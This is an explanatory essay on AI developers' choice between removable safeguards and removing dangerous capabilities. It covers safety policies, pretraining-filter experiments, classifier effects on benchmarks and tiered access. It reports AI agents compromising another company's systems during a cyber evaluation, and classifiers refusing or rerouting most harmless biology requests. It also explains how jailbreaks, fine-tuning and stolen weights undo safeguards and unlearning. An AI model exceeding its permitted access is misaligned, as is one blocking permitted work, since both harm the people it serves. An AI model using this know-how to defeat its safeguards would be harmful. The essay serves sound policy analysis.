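# Why AI Developers Prefer Removable Safeguards to Permanent Limits on Dangerous Capabilities

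## Two ways to handle a dangerous capability, and the argument about incentives

Developers train large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. They first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which is called pretraining, and then train it further on chosen tasks and on examples of how it should behave. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet.

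Useful and dangerous abilities overlap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives coding as an example. A model that writes good software is valuable to legitimate users, but the same skill could help someone attack computer systems. In biology, a model that speeds up the search for cures may also make a weapon easier to build.

A developer can leave a dangerous ability in a model's weights and put removable safeguards around it, or keep the ability out of the weights. A removable safeguard is a protection outside the core capability that the developer can adjust or switch off without retraining the model. One example is a misuse classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and responses and blocks or reroutes dangerous ones. Rerouting is often a fallback, in which the developer sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing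 it. Another safeguard is an access tier, a level of permission that gives vetted customers fewer restrictions than the public. Keeping the ability out of the weights is called capability restraint, and developers can do it by filtering training data, omitting training tasks or removing what the model has learned.

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a new model and could not rule out that it might help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that all three responded with tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. One explanation is that a developer can still earn money from an ability it guards, but not from one the model lacks.

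### What crossing a threshold obliges a developer to do

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a developer's safety policy or in law, above which the developer must add protections. Anthropic describes the principle behind its first safety policy, from 2023, as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, then stricter safeguards follow.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold in each. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. A model reaches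 Critical when it could create an unprecedented route to harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

At the High capability level, OpenAI commits to having security controls during a model's development and safeguards against misuse before its release. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In 2025 the company had not worked out which safeguards would be sufficient at that level, so it committed to halt further development until it had. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists that gap among the framework's weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and in August the company promised to revise it.

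OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. In July, OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Those safeguards left the ability in the model's weights. They included training Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, classifiers, monitoring of the model's own actions, and narrow access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

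Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) instead sets out, for each threshold, both what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, grant exemptions to trusted users, pay outsiders to find weaknesses, and guard the model's weights. Where a model could replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon, Anthropic will extend protections at least that strong to more uses. At that level, it recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-funded teams could not reliably defeat the safeguards or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside explanation of the rewritten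 policy, confirms that Anthropic commits to the protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Anthropic makes no such promise about the industry-wide recommendations.

A threshold can cover more than a single model. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it considers met if it observes or expects the pace of progress to double, plausibly because of automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. Meeting the threshold leads to a programme of security research, complete logs of Anthropic's AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review.

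These lists alone don't show that developers prefer safeguards to permanent limits. The policies include safeguards because a developer needs them once it has left a dangerous ability in its model. Thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a developer that keeps the ability out of the weights stays below the threshold and avoids the obligations that come with it. This gives developers a commercial reason to leave the ability out.

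### Who can undo the measure

Whether a measure is permanent depends on who is trying to undo it. A developer may be able to remove a safeguard in a minute, even if users cannot get around it. An outsider may need only a few dozen training examples to undo a limit that the developer meant to be permanent.

How hard it is to get past safeguards also depends on what the attacker has. Someone who can reach the model only through the developer's service must find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Bengio and colleagues report that in tests of one family of jailbreaks, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time. Someone who has the weights, either by theft or because the developer published them, has a much easier task. The classifier and the access rules run on the developer's computers, so they don't come with the weights.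 The attacker can also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Weight security, the measures that keep model weights from being stolen, is therefore important.

| Measure | What the developer does to undo it | What an attacker does to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Changes a setting | Finds a jailbreak; with the weights, nothing |
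| Access tier | Changes a permission | Passes as a vetted customer; with the weights, nothing |
| Refusal training | Fine-tunes the model again | Finds a jailbreak, or fine-tunes the weights |
| Unlearning after training | Fine-tunes the model again | Fine-tunes the weights on a small set of examples |
| Omitted training tasks | Runs the missing training | Needs the weights, suitable tasks and computing power |
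| Pretraining data filtering | Trains the model on the withheld material | Needs the weights, the material and computing power |

Refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests, fits neither definition well. It is not restraint, because the model keeps the ability, but the developer cannot simply switch it off, because it is part of the model's weights. It can still allow some adjustment. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, so Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from them.

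Unlearning is further training that aims to erase something the model has learned. It is intended as restraint, but it offers little protection once others have the weights. Bengio and colleagues review research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. Pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the text a model first learns from, holds up better in the evidence they cite. However, training collections are so large that a developer can hardly be sure of catching everything, and filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

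The line between the two options is blurred even for filtering. Suppose a developer removes all the dangerous virology from its training data and releases the model. A year later a pharmaceutical customer asks for that knowledge, and the developer, which still has the documents, trains the model on them. A business decision ended the restraint, just as it could have removed a classifier. The developer could also have kept an unfiltered version for its own staff from the beginning, because filtering limits a particular set of weights and not the company that made them. The two options differ in the effort needed to reverse them. Removing a classifier means changing a setting, while restoring filtered knowledge takes data, computing power and a new round of testing.

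### The argument in five premises

The commercial case for removable safeguards runs as follows.

1. Developers compete on measured performance and on what customers will pay for.
2. Safeguards preserve performance that removing the capability would lose.
3. Developers can tune safeguards for each customer.
4. Developers can loosen safeguards later.
5. Monitoring and weight security cost less than these gains are worth.

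Therefore developers will prefer removable safeguards to capability restraint.

The conclusion depends on only some of the premises. If removing a dangerous capability greatly reduces a model's performance, a developer would have reason to choose safeguards even if it treated all customers alike and never loosened those safeguards. The first and last premises are necessary, because a company has no reason to act on gains that nobody pays for or that cost more than they bring in.

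Anthropic assumes in its policy that competition matters. It argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. This is its stated reason for no longer promising to meet the industry-wide standard alone. OpenAI has made a similar point, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. It wants developers to prove their safeguards before each new threshold, so that cautious companies do not lose out commercially. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 probably adds to the pressure. Legal experts told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the demands of a public company could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky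 model. The premise that competition matters would fail if customers paid extra for models without dangerous abilities, or if so few used those abilities that nobody missed them. A law that imposed the same restraint on every competitor would also greatly weaken it.

The claim about performance is that removing a capability weakens a model while guarding it does not, and either part could be wrong. If a developer could filter out dangerous biology and keep its scores everywhere else, removal would affect only a narrow group of users. Cybersecurity looks harder, because attacking software takes skills so close to those needed for writing it. The Astra release gives some reason to doubt that a guarded model keeps its performance. OpenAI displayed cyber results from Astra with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defensive security work, not from the default version.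 OpenAI also warned of false positives, in which safeguards block or reroute harmless requests, including in work with no obvious link to security. A customer who runs into them often enough has a weaker model than the published scores suggest.

Anthropic's plans from October 2024 already included tiered access, in which it would adjust safeguards for partners after checking their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work (Anthropic, 2026). Vetting could cost as much as the extra access earns, though, or too few customers might want that access. A developer that chose restraint could also offer much of the same variety by selling two sets of weights, one with the ability and one without, but it would have to train and maintain both models.

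The freedom to loosen a safeguard has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and planned to recalibrate them. The option value would be small if developers rarely loosened safeguards, or if retraining became easy enough to restore the ability in a restrained model almost as quickly as loosening a safeguard would. It would also shrink if loosening were hard to reverse, because a developer can restore a classifier but cannot take back what users learned in the meantime.

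OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tighter security. These costs are substantial, but most of them come from watching for unauthorised actions by models during OpenAI's own training and testing, so they are a poor guide to the cost of screening customers. The relevant cost is the extra expense of keeping one dangerous ability. A developer that removed the biology and kept the cyber skills would still have to protect its weights, which any developer guards against rivals anyway. The expected cost of failure also counts. NPR quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its safeguards and access rules may prove inadequate. If one serious failure could cost more than years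 of revenue from the ability, the premise is false however little the classifiers cost.

### Incentives and explanations

If all five premises hold, incentives favour removable safeguards, but developers may have chosen them for other reasons. Defenders need cyber skills to find flaws before attackers do, and OpenAI gives this as a central aim of its safety approach. Filtering is hard to do thoroughly, so a developer may doubt that it would work. A developer may also sincerely believe that good safeguards are enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. He could be right even though he runs Anthropic, which profits if he is.

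OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and accepts slower releases to meet its safety requirements. Amodei has listed decisions that cost Anthropic money, including aggressive biology filtering and the delay of its Mythos model, while granting that one could suggest ulterior motives for each. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. These decisions do show that short-term revenue does not decide everything. But they are weaker evidence against the argument about incentives than they look, because a company that delays a model keeps the capability and can sell it later, just as it can remove a classifier.

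Better evidence would come from comparing capabilities that are equally dangerous but differ in commercial value. If developers put safeguards on the ones that sell and remove the ones hardly anyone pays for, the commercial explanation becomes much more plausible. If they put safeguards on both, their reasons are more likely technical or a matter of conviction. A developer removing a lucrative capability while its rivals kept theirs would be the hardest case to explain commercially.

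## Whether safeguards preserve benchmark scores that removal would lose

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish benchmark scores with each new model, and buyers use them to compare rivals. Safeguards preserve performance that removal would lose only if a model loses fewer points when classifiers intercept some of its work than when its developer keeps a dangerous subject out of the weights. Researchers have measured the loss from removal only on small models. Anthropic and several outside testers measured the loss from classifiers in the summer of 2026, on one of the strongest models then on sale.

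### How a filter works

Pretraining collections hold hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of automatic filter at Anthropic. The most accurate on their test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's larger models, but scanning the whole collection with it would have taken too much computing power, so they chose a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate.

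In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University saved computing power by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data in two stages. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons, then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. The rest went to a small classifier, because a keyword search cannot distinguish advice on washing salad from a paper on making viruses more infectious if both mention "pathogen". The team had trained the classifier on 198,184 examples to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. It estimated the probability that each document was dangerous, and the team discarded documents that scored above a cutoff. Running the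 classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the language model.

The filter's cutoff largely determines how much performance the model loses. A higher cutoff keeps more harmless text but also lets more dangerous text through. A finding that filtering didn't hurt a model's performance therefore means little until we know how much dangerous knowledge the filter removed.

### What removal cost in three experiments

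O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, the team used only the keyword search and removed every document it caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final phase that favours high-quality text. A third model had the milder two-stage filter in that final phase. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so a filtered model could not do worse merely because it had less training data.

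The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions. The questions test proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons maker would need. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team kept the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filter also lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions, though less than circuit breaking did, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles how a model processes dangerous text.

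O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models kept their general knowledge in 53 subjects, their common sense about everyday situations, and their ability to follow a long passage. They found no apparent net loss outside biology. They also tracked high-school and college biology, the harmless subjects closest to the dangerous ones. They left virology and medical genetics out of the scores they meant to protect, because those subjects overlap heavily with the questions they wanted the models to fail.

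That was reasonable for the experiment, but it means none of the protected scores reflects what a virologist would lose. Part of the drop on WMDP-Bio is also a loss to honest users. One of the benchmark's topics is research on viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells. A company developing gene therapies needs to know the answer to one of the sample questions, which is about which vector works well in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

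The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods such as circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as a customer might do, did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

Anthropic's experiment shows more clearly how the loss in benchmark scores depends on the cutoff. Chen and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on the full collection and one on a filtered collection with the same number of documents. They targeted a wider range of material, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the cutoff they preferred, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, natural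 science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy.

Two-thirds of the measured knowledge survived the filter, and the model had little of it to begin with. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, chemistry and biology scores fell most. Their result supports partial removal with little loss in benchmark scores, but it doesn't show how much a developer would lose by removing enough to do without classifiers. A filter's accuracy on test documents was also a poor guide to how it would perform. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check should have made the filter more precise, but it left the model slightly better at the dangerous questions than it had been with no filter.

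Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents may do less damage. Rathi and Radford (2026) took this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. One of their sample texts is an article on growing vegetables in water that briefly mentions food poisoning. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove only the few medical words. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few for any real dangerous ability, so the researchers removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology.

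The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in less related subjects did not change. When Rathi and Radford compared filters that removed equal amounts of medical ability, the token filter reduced biology performance less than the document filter did.

The filters also became more effective as the models grew. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Aggressive filtering lowered performance across the board, but larger models handled it better, apparently because they could learn neighbouring subjects from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might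 pick up a dangerous skill from the few passages the filters miss.

### How far these results reach

None of these models comes close to the most capable models of the day. O'Brien and colleagues made their keyword list with Llama 3.3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters as the models they trained, and they acknowledge that their models are weaker than other open models of the same size. Chen and colleagues describe the size of theirs only as "medium". The preserved scores come mostly from short questions and from predicting text. Buyers in 2026 also pay for long tasks such as repairing software or analysing genetic data, which none of the three teams tested. A filter could leave scores on textbook questions unchanged and still make a model worse at those tasks.

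No developer appears to have published how much performance a frontier model lost when its training data was filtered. Several have said that they filter, including OpenAI, which removed hazardous biosecurity material in particular from the training data of an open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of these statements gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result. Stella Biderman, one of the team, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the large companies have the resources to research filtering but keep their pretraining secret because of competition and copyright concerns. Some may well have tested the effect of filtering privately, so a developer's preference for safeguards could rest on internal results that outsiders cannot check, or on no results at all.

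All three experiments removed scientific or medical knowledge. None tried to remove the ability to attack software while keeping the ability to write it, which is probably where removal would lower benchmark scores most. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work on precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but finding a flaw in a program depends much more on understanding programs in general. Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 5 model without cyber tasks, but the model still improved substantially at them, which the company attributes to its greater general ability.

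### Dangerous information in the prompt

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it that someone supplies. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked their models the questions with and without the relevant abstract. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences held when the team combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

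Web search weakens filtering as a protection, and many AI products now have it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person whose model can find a dangerous paper could also have found it without the model, so the extra help may be small. But in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien argues that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe and that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models become more capable.

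The same finding reduces what developers lose through removal. If a filtered model can work from documents, a drug company could give it papers from its own library and recover some of what the filter took out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. The experiment didn't measure how much such users would recover, though. The team wanted questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract in hand, and planning a series of experiments is much harder than looking something up.

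### What classifiers did to Fable 5's scores

In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with additional classifiers, which trigger on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. When a classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests, the two models have the same weights, so the difference between their scores is a fairly clean measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance.

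According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs much like Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger and much like Opus 4.8 where they do. In cybersecurity, then, the public got roughly the previous model's performance. The ability remained in the weights but did not show up in the scores of the product most customers could buy.

How much this affects a benchmark score depends on how many tasks trigger the classifiers. Frontier-Bench v0.1 has 74 difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, with an emphasis on science and engineering. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which followed in July, that Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of the calls to the model, in 26% of the trials. Opus 5's classifiers flagged 5% of calls, in 4% of trials. Both models fell back to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored 44.4%, Fable 5 33.7% and Opus 4.8 18.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6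 Sol scored 37.5% in the same set-up without triggering a classifier.

A score obtained with fallback is a weighted average of two models. If a share *f* of the trials falls back, then

published score = (1 − *f*) × *A* + *f* × *B*,

where *A* is the guarded model's average on the trials it handles itself and *B* is the average on the flagged trials. Suppose that the flagged trials were no harder than the others and that Opus 4.8 earned its usual 18.7% on them. Fable 5 would then have averaged about 39% on its own trials, and the classifiers would have cost it some five points. This is only a rough estimate. The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard or easy, and Opus 4.8 may have taken over partway through. Classifiers probably don't explain the whole gap to Opus 5, which sells at half the price and which Anthropic considers no more capable than Fable 5 overall.

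The result also depends on the tester's settings. In Anthropic's own applications, a flagged request to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 automatically. Testers mostly use the API, where a flagged request failed unless they had turned on the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how different testers dealt with this.

| Test of Fable 5 | Score with Opus 4.8's answers included | Score by another method |
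|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (an overall score from the testing company Vals AI) | 75.14% | 74.92%, counting refusals as failures |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions, run by Vals AI) | 93.18% | 55.56%, counting refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks with checkable outcomes) | 22.0% | 22.8%, on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone |

The scoring method hardly affects the overall index, but on graduate-level science it moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions in biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a composite of ten tests, included the fallback model's answers and published a blended score. About 8% of its tasks fell back, most of them science questions, and Fable 5 still came first. The blended score is a fair guide for a customer who has the fallback switched on, but a poor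 guide to Fable 5 or the fallback model alone.

A safeguard can also leave a model with no score on a benchmark. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, refused to share its private questions on those terms, and Anthropic's July table has no ARC result for Fable 5.

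Most customers noticed the classifiers much less than these tests suggest. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early data, in which over 95% of sessions with Fable 5 involved no fallback. Advanced science makes up far more of the benchmarks than of everyday use, so benchmark scores exaggerate how much the classifiers affect a typical customer. The average over all sessions, however, understates the effect on someone who works in biology or computer security all day.

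### Which model a published score describes

Anthropic's July table compares Opus 5 with several other models. The "Fable 5" column lists 66.0 on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, but a footnote attributes that score to Mythos 5, a version that the public cannot use. It is the best result in the row, ahead of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.8 for Opus 5. In the June document, Anthropic chose which of the two versions to report for each test and noted its choice. Most of those results are for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a summary of the document on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. Where both versions have a score, the difference can be tiny. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the wiki lists 95.5 for Mythos 5 and 95 for Fable 5. Digital Applied's blog (2026) also finds Fable 5 only slightly behind on most coding tests, even though 20.9% of Fable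 5's trials on one of them, Terminal-Bench, fell back to Opus 4.8.

A developer that uses removable safeguards can publish benchmark scores for the same model with the safeguards on and off. The first set describes the public product, and the second lets the company advertise the restricted version and show rivals and investors what it can build. A developer that had filtered out the same ability would have only the lower scores to show. Safeguards therefore offer a commercial advantage even if the guarded version does no better than a filtered model would.

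A model's score with safeguards on can also rise without any new training. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 beats its predecessor on all of Anthropic's life-science tests, so Fable 5's score on a biology benchmark run with fallback would probably have improved. Anthropic also made Opus 5's cyber classifiers less restrictive and expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The company kept the two-version arrangement in September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes them as one model, with classifiers added for the public.

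### Whether limiting a capability hinders commercial objectives

In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that limiting a model's capabilities can hinder commercial objectives. That is surely possible, but whether a particular limit does so depends on who was paying for the ability. The filtering experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether sales would fall.

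The remark is most persuasive for subjects close to the dangerous one. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 advertises gains over the previous model of 10.2 percentage points in organic chemistry and 7.7 points on tasks involving proteins, and it quotes a customer who analyses genomes. Chen and colleagues also saw damage in chemistry and biology when they filtered too aggressively. A filter that lowered a frontier model's scores in those subjects by several points would cancel much of the improvement that Anthropic advertised.

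Classifiers can hinder commercial objectives in the same way. In June 2026, Fable 5 refused nearly every biology question or passed it to an older model. The experimental filters were in one respect more selective, since they were meant to leave ordinary biology alone and reduced the larger Rathi and Radford models' ability in it only slightly. The comparison is loose, because a model with a few billion parameters has little advanced biology to lose. Still, Fable 5's classifiers made it much less useful for harmless science, and Anthropic released it anyway. The company could accept that loss partly because it had a good fallback and could narrow the classifiers later.

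The evidence supports the premise that safeguards preserve benchmark scores only in a narrower form than the argument about incentives needs. In biology, published evidence does not show that removal lowers a model's general performance more than classifiers do. Small models lost little outside the filtered subject and those closest to it, but nobody has published an equivalent result for frontier models. In cybersecurity, the premise is probably true, but none of these experiments tested it. Safeguards clearly preserve the performance that developers can sell to vetted customers and the scores they can publish for the unguarded version. A developer that withholds dangerous material from training need not lose these permanently, since Rathi and Radford think it could train the material back in fairly efficiently.

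A developer could test this directly by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same frontier model and publishing both sets of scores. Anthropic has already made that kind of comparison possible for classifiers by releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with the same weights.

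## Selling different levels of access to different customers

Anthropic could publish two sets of scores for one model because it sold that model in two versions. According to the argument about incentives, being able to sell different versions is a commercial advantage of removable safeguards. A developer can relax a classifier for a security firm and leave it on for everyone else, but if it keeps an ability out of the weights, no customer gets it. This is a reason to prefer safeguards only if the developer benefits from offering the extra access and has no equally good way to provide it without classifiers.

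### Why a seller would restrict its own product

Companies often sell a better and a worse version of the same product, which economists call versioning. The usual purpose is price discrimination, which means charging more to customers who are willing to pay more. In *Damaged Goods* (1996), Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee examined a form of versioning in which the seller makes the cheaper version by impairing the more expensive one. IBM sold a low-cost laser printer that was nearly identical to its standard model but had been slowed from ten pages a minute to five. Intel made a cheaper 486 processor by disabling the chip's mathematics unit. Impairing the product didn't save these companies money, but it let them sell to customers with less to spend without cutting the price for everyone else.

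Suppose a developer has a model with strong hacking skills and 100 possible customers. Forty are security firms, each of which would pay up to $100 a month for the full model and up to $50 for a version that won't do security work. The other 60 are ordinary software companies. They never use the hacking skills, so each would pay up to $30 a month for either version. This example ignores running costs.

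| What the developer sells | Security firms pay | Software companies pay | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model at a low price | $30 | $30 | $3,000 |
| Full model at a high price | $100 | Do not buy | $4,000 |
| Two versions at two prices | $80 | $30 | $5,000 |
| Two versions at one price | $30 | $30 | $3,000 |
| One version, hacking skills removed | $30 | $30 | $3,000 |

The developer cannot charge security firms $100 once a $30 version exists. A firm that bought the restricted version would get something it values at $50 for $30, a gain of $20, so it will choose the full model only if that leaves it at least $20 better off as well. The most it will pay is therefore $80. In general,

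price of full version − price of restricted version ≤ value of full version − value of restricted version,

where both values are those of the customer who wants the full version.

Compared with selling only to security firms at $100, selling two versions at different prices leaves nobody worse off. The security firms save $20 each, the software companies get a model, and the developer earns $1,000 more. Deneckere and McAfee showed that selling an impaired version of a product can have this effect, but it doesn't always. With 20 security firms and 80 software companies, the developer's most profitable single price would be $30, and adding a second version would raise the price for each security firm from $30 to $80.

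A developer that charges the same price for both versions earns $3,000, the same as it would earn if it removed the hacking skills altogether. At equal prices, access tiers add revenue only if security firms would not buy the restricted version or if they use the full version more.

### One model, two names and one price

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. In June it did so by releasing Fable 5, the guarded version of its next model, Mythos 5, to the public.

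Anthropic tells Fable 5's users whenever a classifier has sent their request to Opus 4.8. The cyber classifiers cover writing attack code, scouting a target and moving through a network after breaking in. When Anthropic ran offensive cyber tests with the fallback off, so that the classifiers blocked requests, Fable 5 made no progress. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. For Fable 5 it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, partly because of a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were broader than it wanted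 and said it accepted this to release the model sooner.

Everyone who already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme for a small number of biology researchers, for whom it would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A bank, a security company and a drug developer would use the same weights with different abilities available, without Anthropic having to do any more training.

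Tiers also gave the US government an option between full release and none when it restricted the model. Anthropic suspended access to both versions soon after the release. Around 100 security researchers protested that the restriction took the best tools away from defenders, and officials later cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a vetted group, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*.

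Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Vetted partners now pay less than half the price of Mythos Preview for a model that Anthropic says is as good or somewhat better.

The identical price is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic created the tiers to charge some customers more. A security firm that values the unlocked cyber skills would presumably pay extra for them, and by the inequality above, Anthropic could charge up to that extra amount without losing the customer, but it lists no such charge. In the example, it chose the fourth row of the table over the third.

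Access tiers can bring in money in ways other than a higher list price. Customers pay by the token, so a firm that runs long searches for software flaws pays far more than one that asks occasional questions, even at the same rate. Security work can use a lot of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, summarising a TechCrunch report, puts the cost of one OpenAI search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, at $1.2 million. Large customers may also negotiate their own terms, which list prices don't show.

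The larger commercial gain in June probably came from the public version. Before Anthropic had the new classifiers, it sold this class of model only to a limited group. Afterwards it could sell to anyone, which in the example adds the 60 software companies. But Anthropic could also have sold the public a model with the dangerous skills filtered out. The tiers add demand from vetted customers who would not have bought a filtered model, or would have used it less. Anthropic described those customers as a small group at launch and has not published how much they spend.

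### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

On August 10, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers of the company's access programme for security work. Customers with Daybreak Blue use general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests. Customers with Daybreak Red can also use models that OpenAI trained specifically for security. OpenAI made the first of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, by training Sol further to find previously unknown flaws, link them into working attacks and refuse less often.

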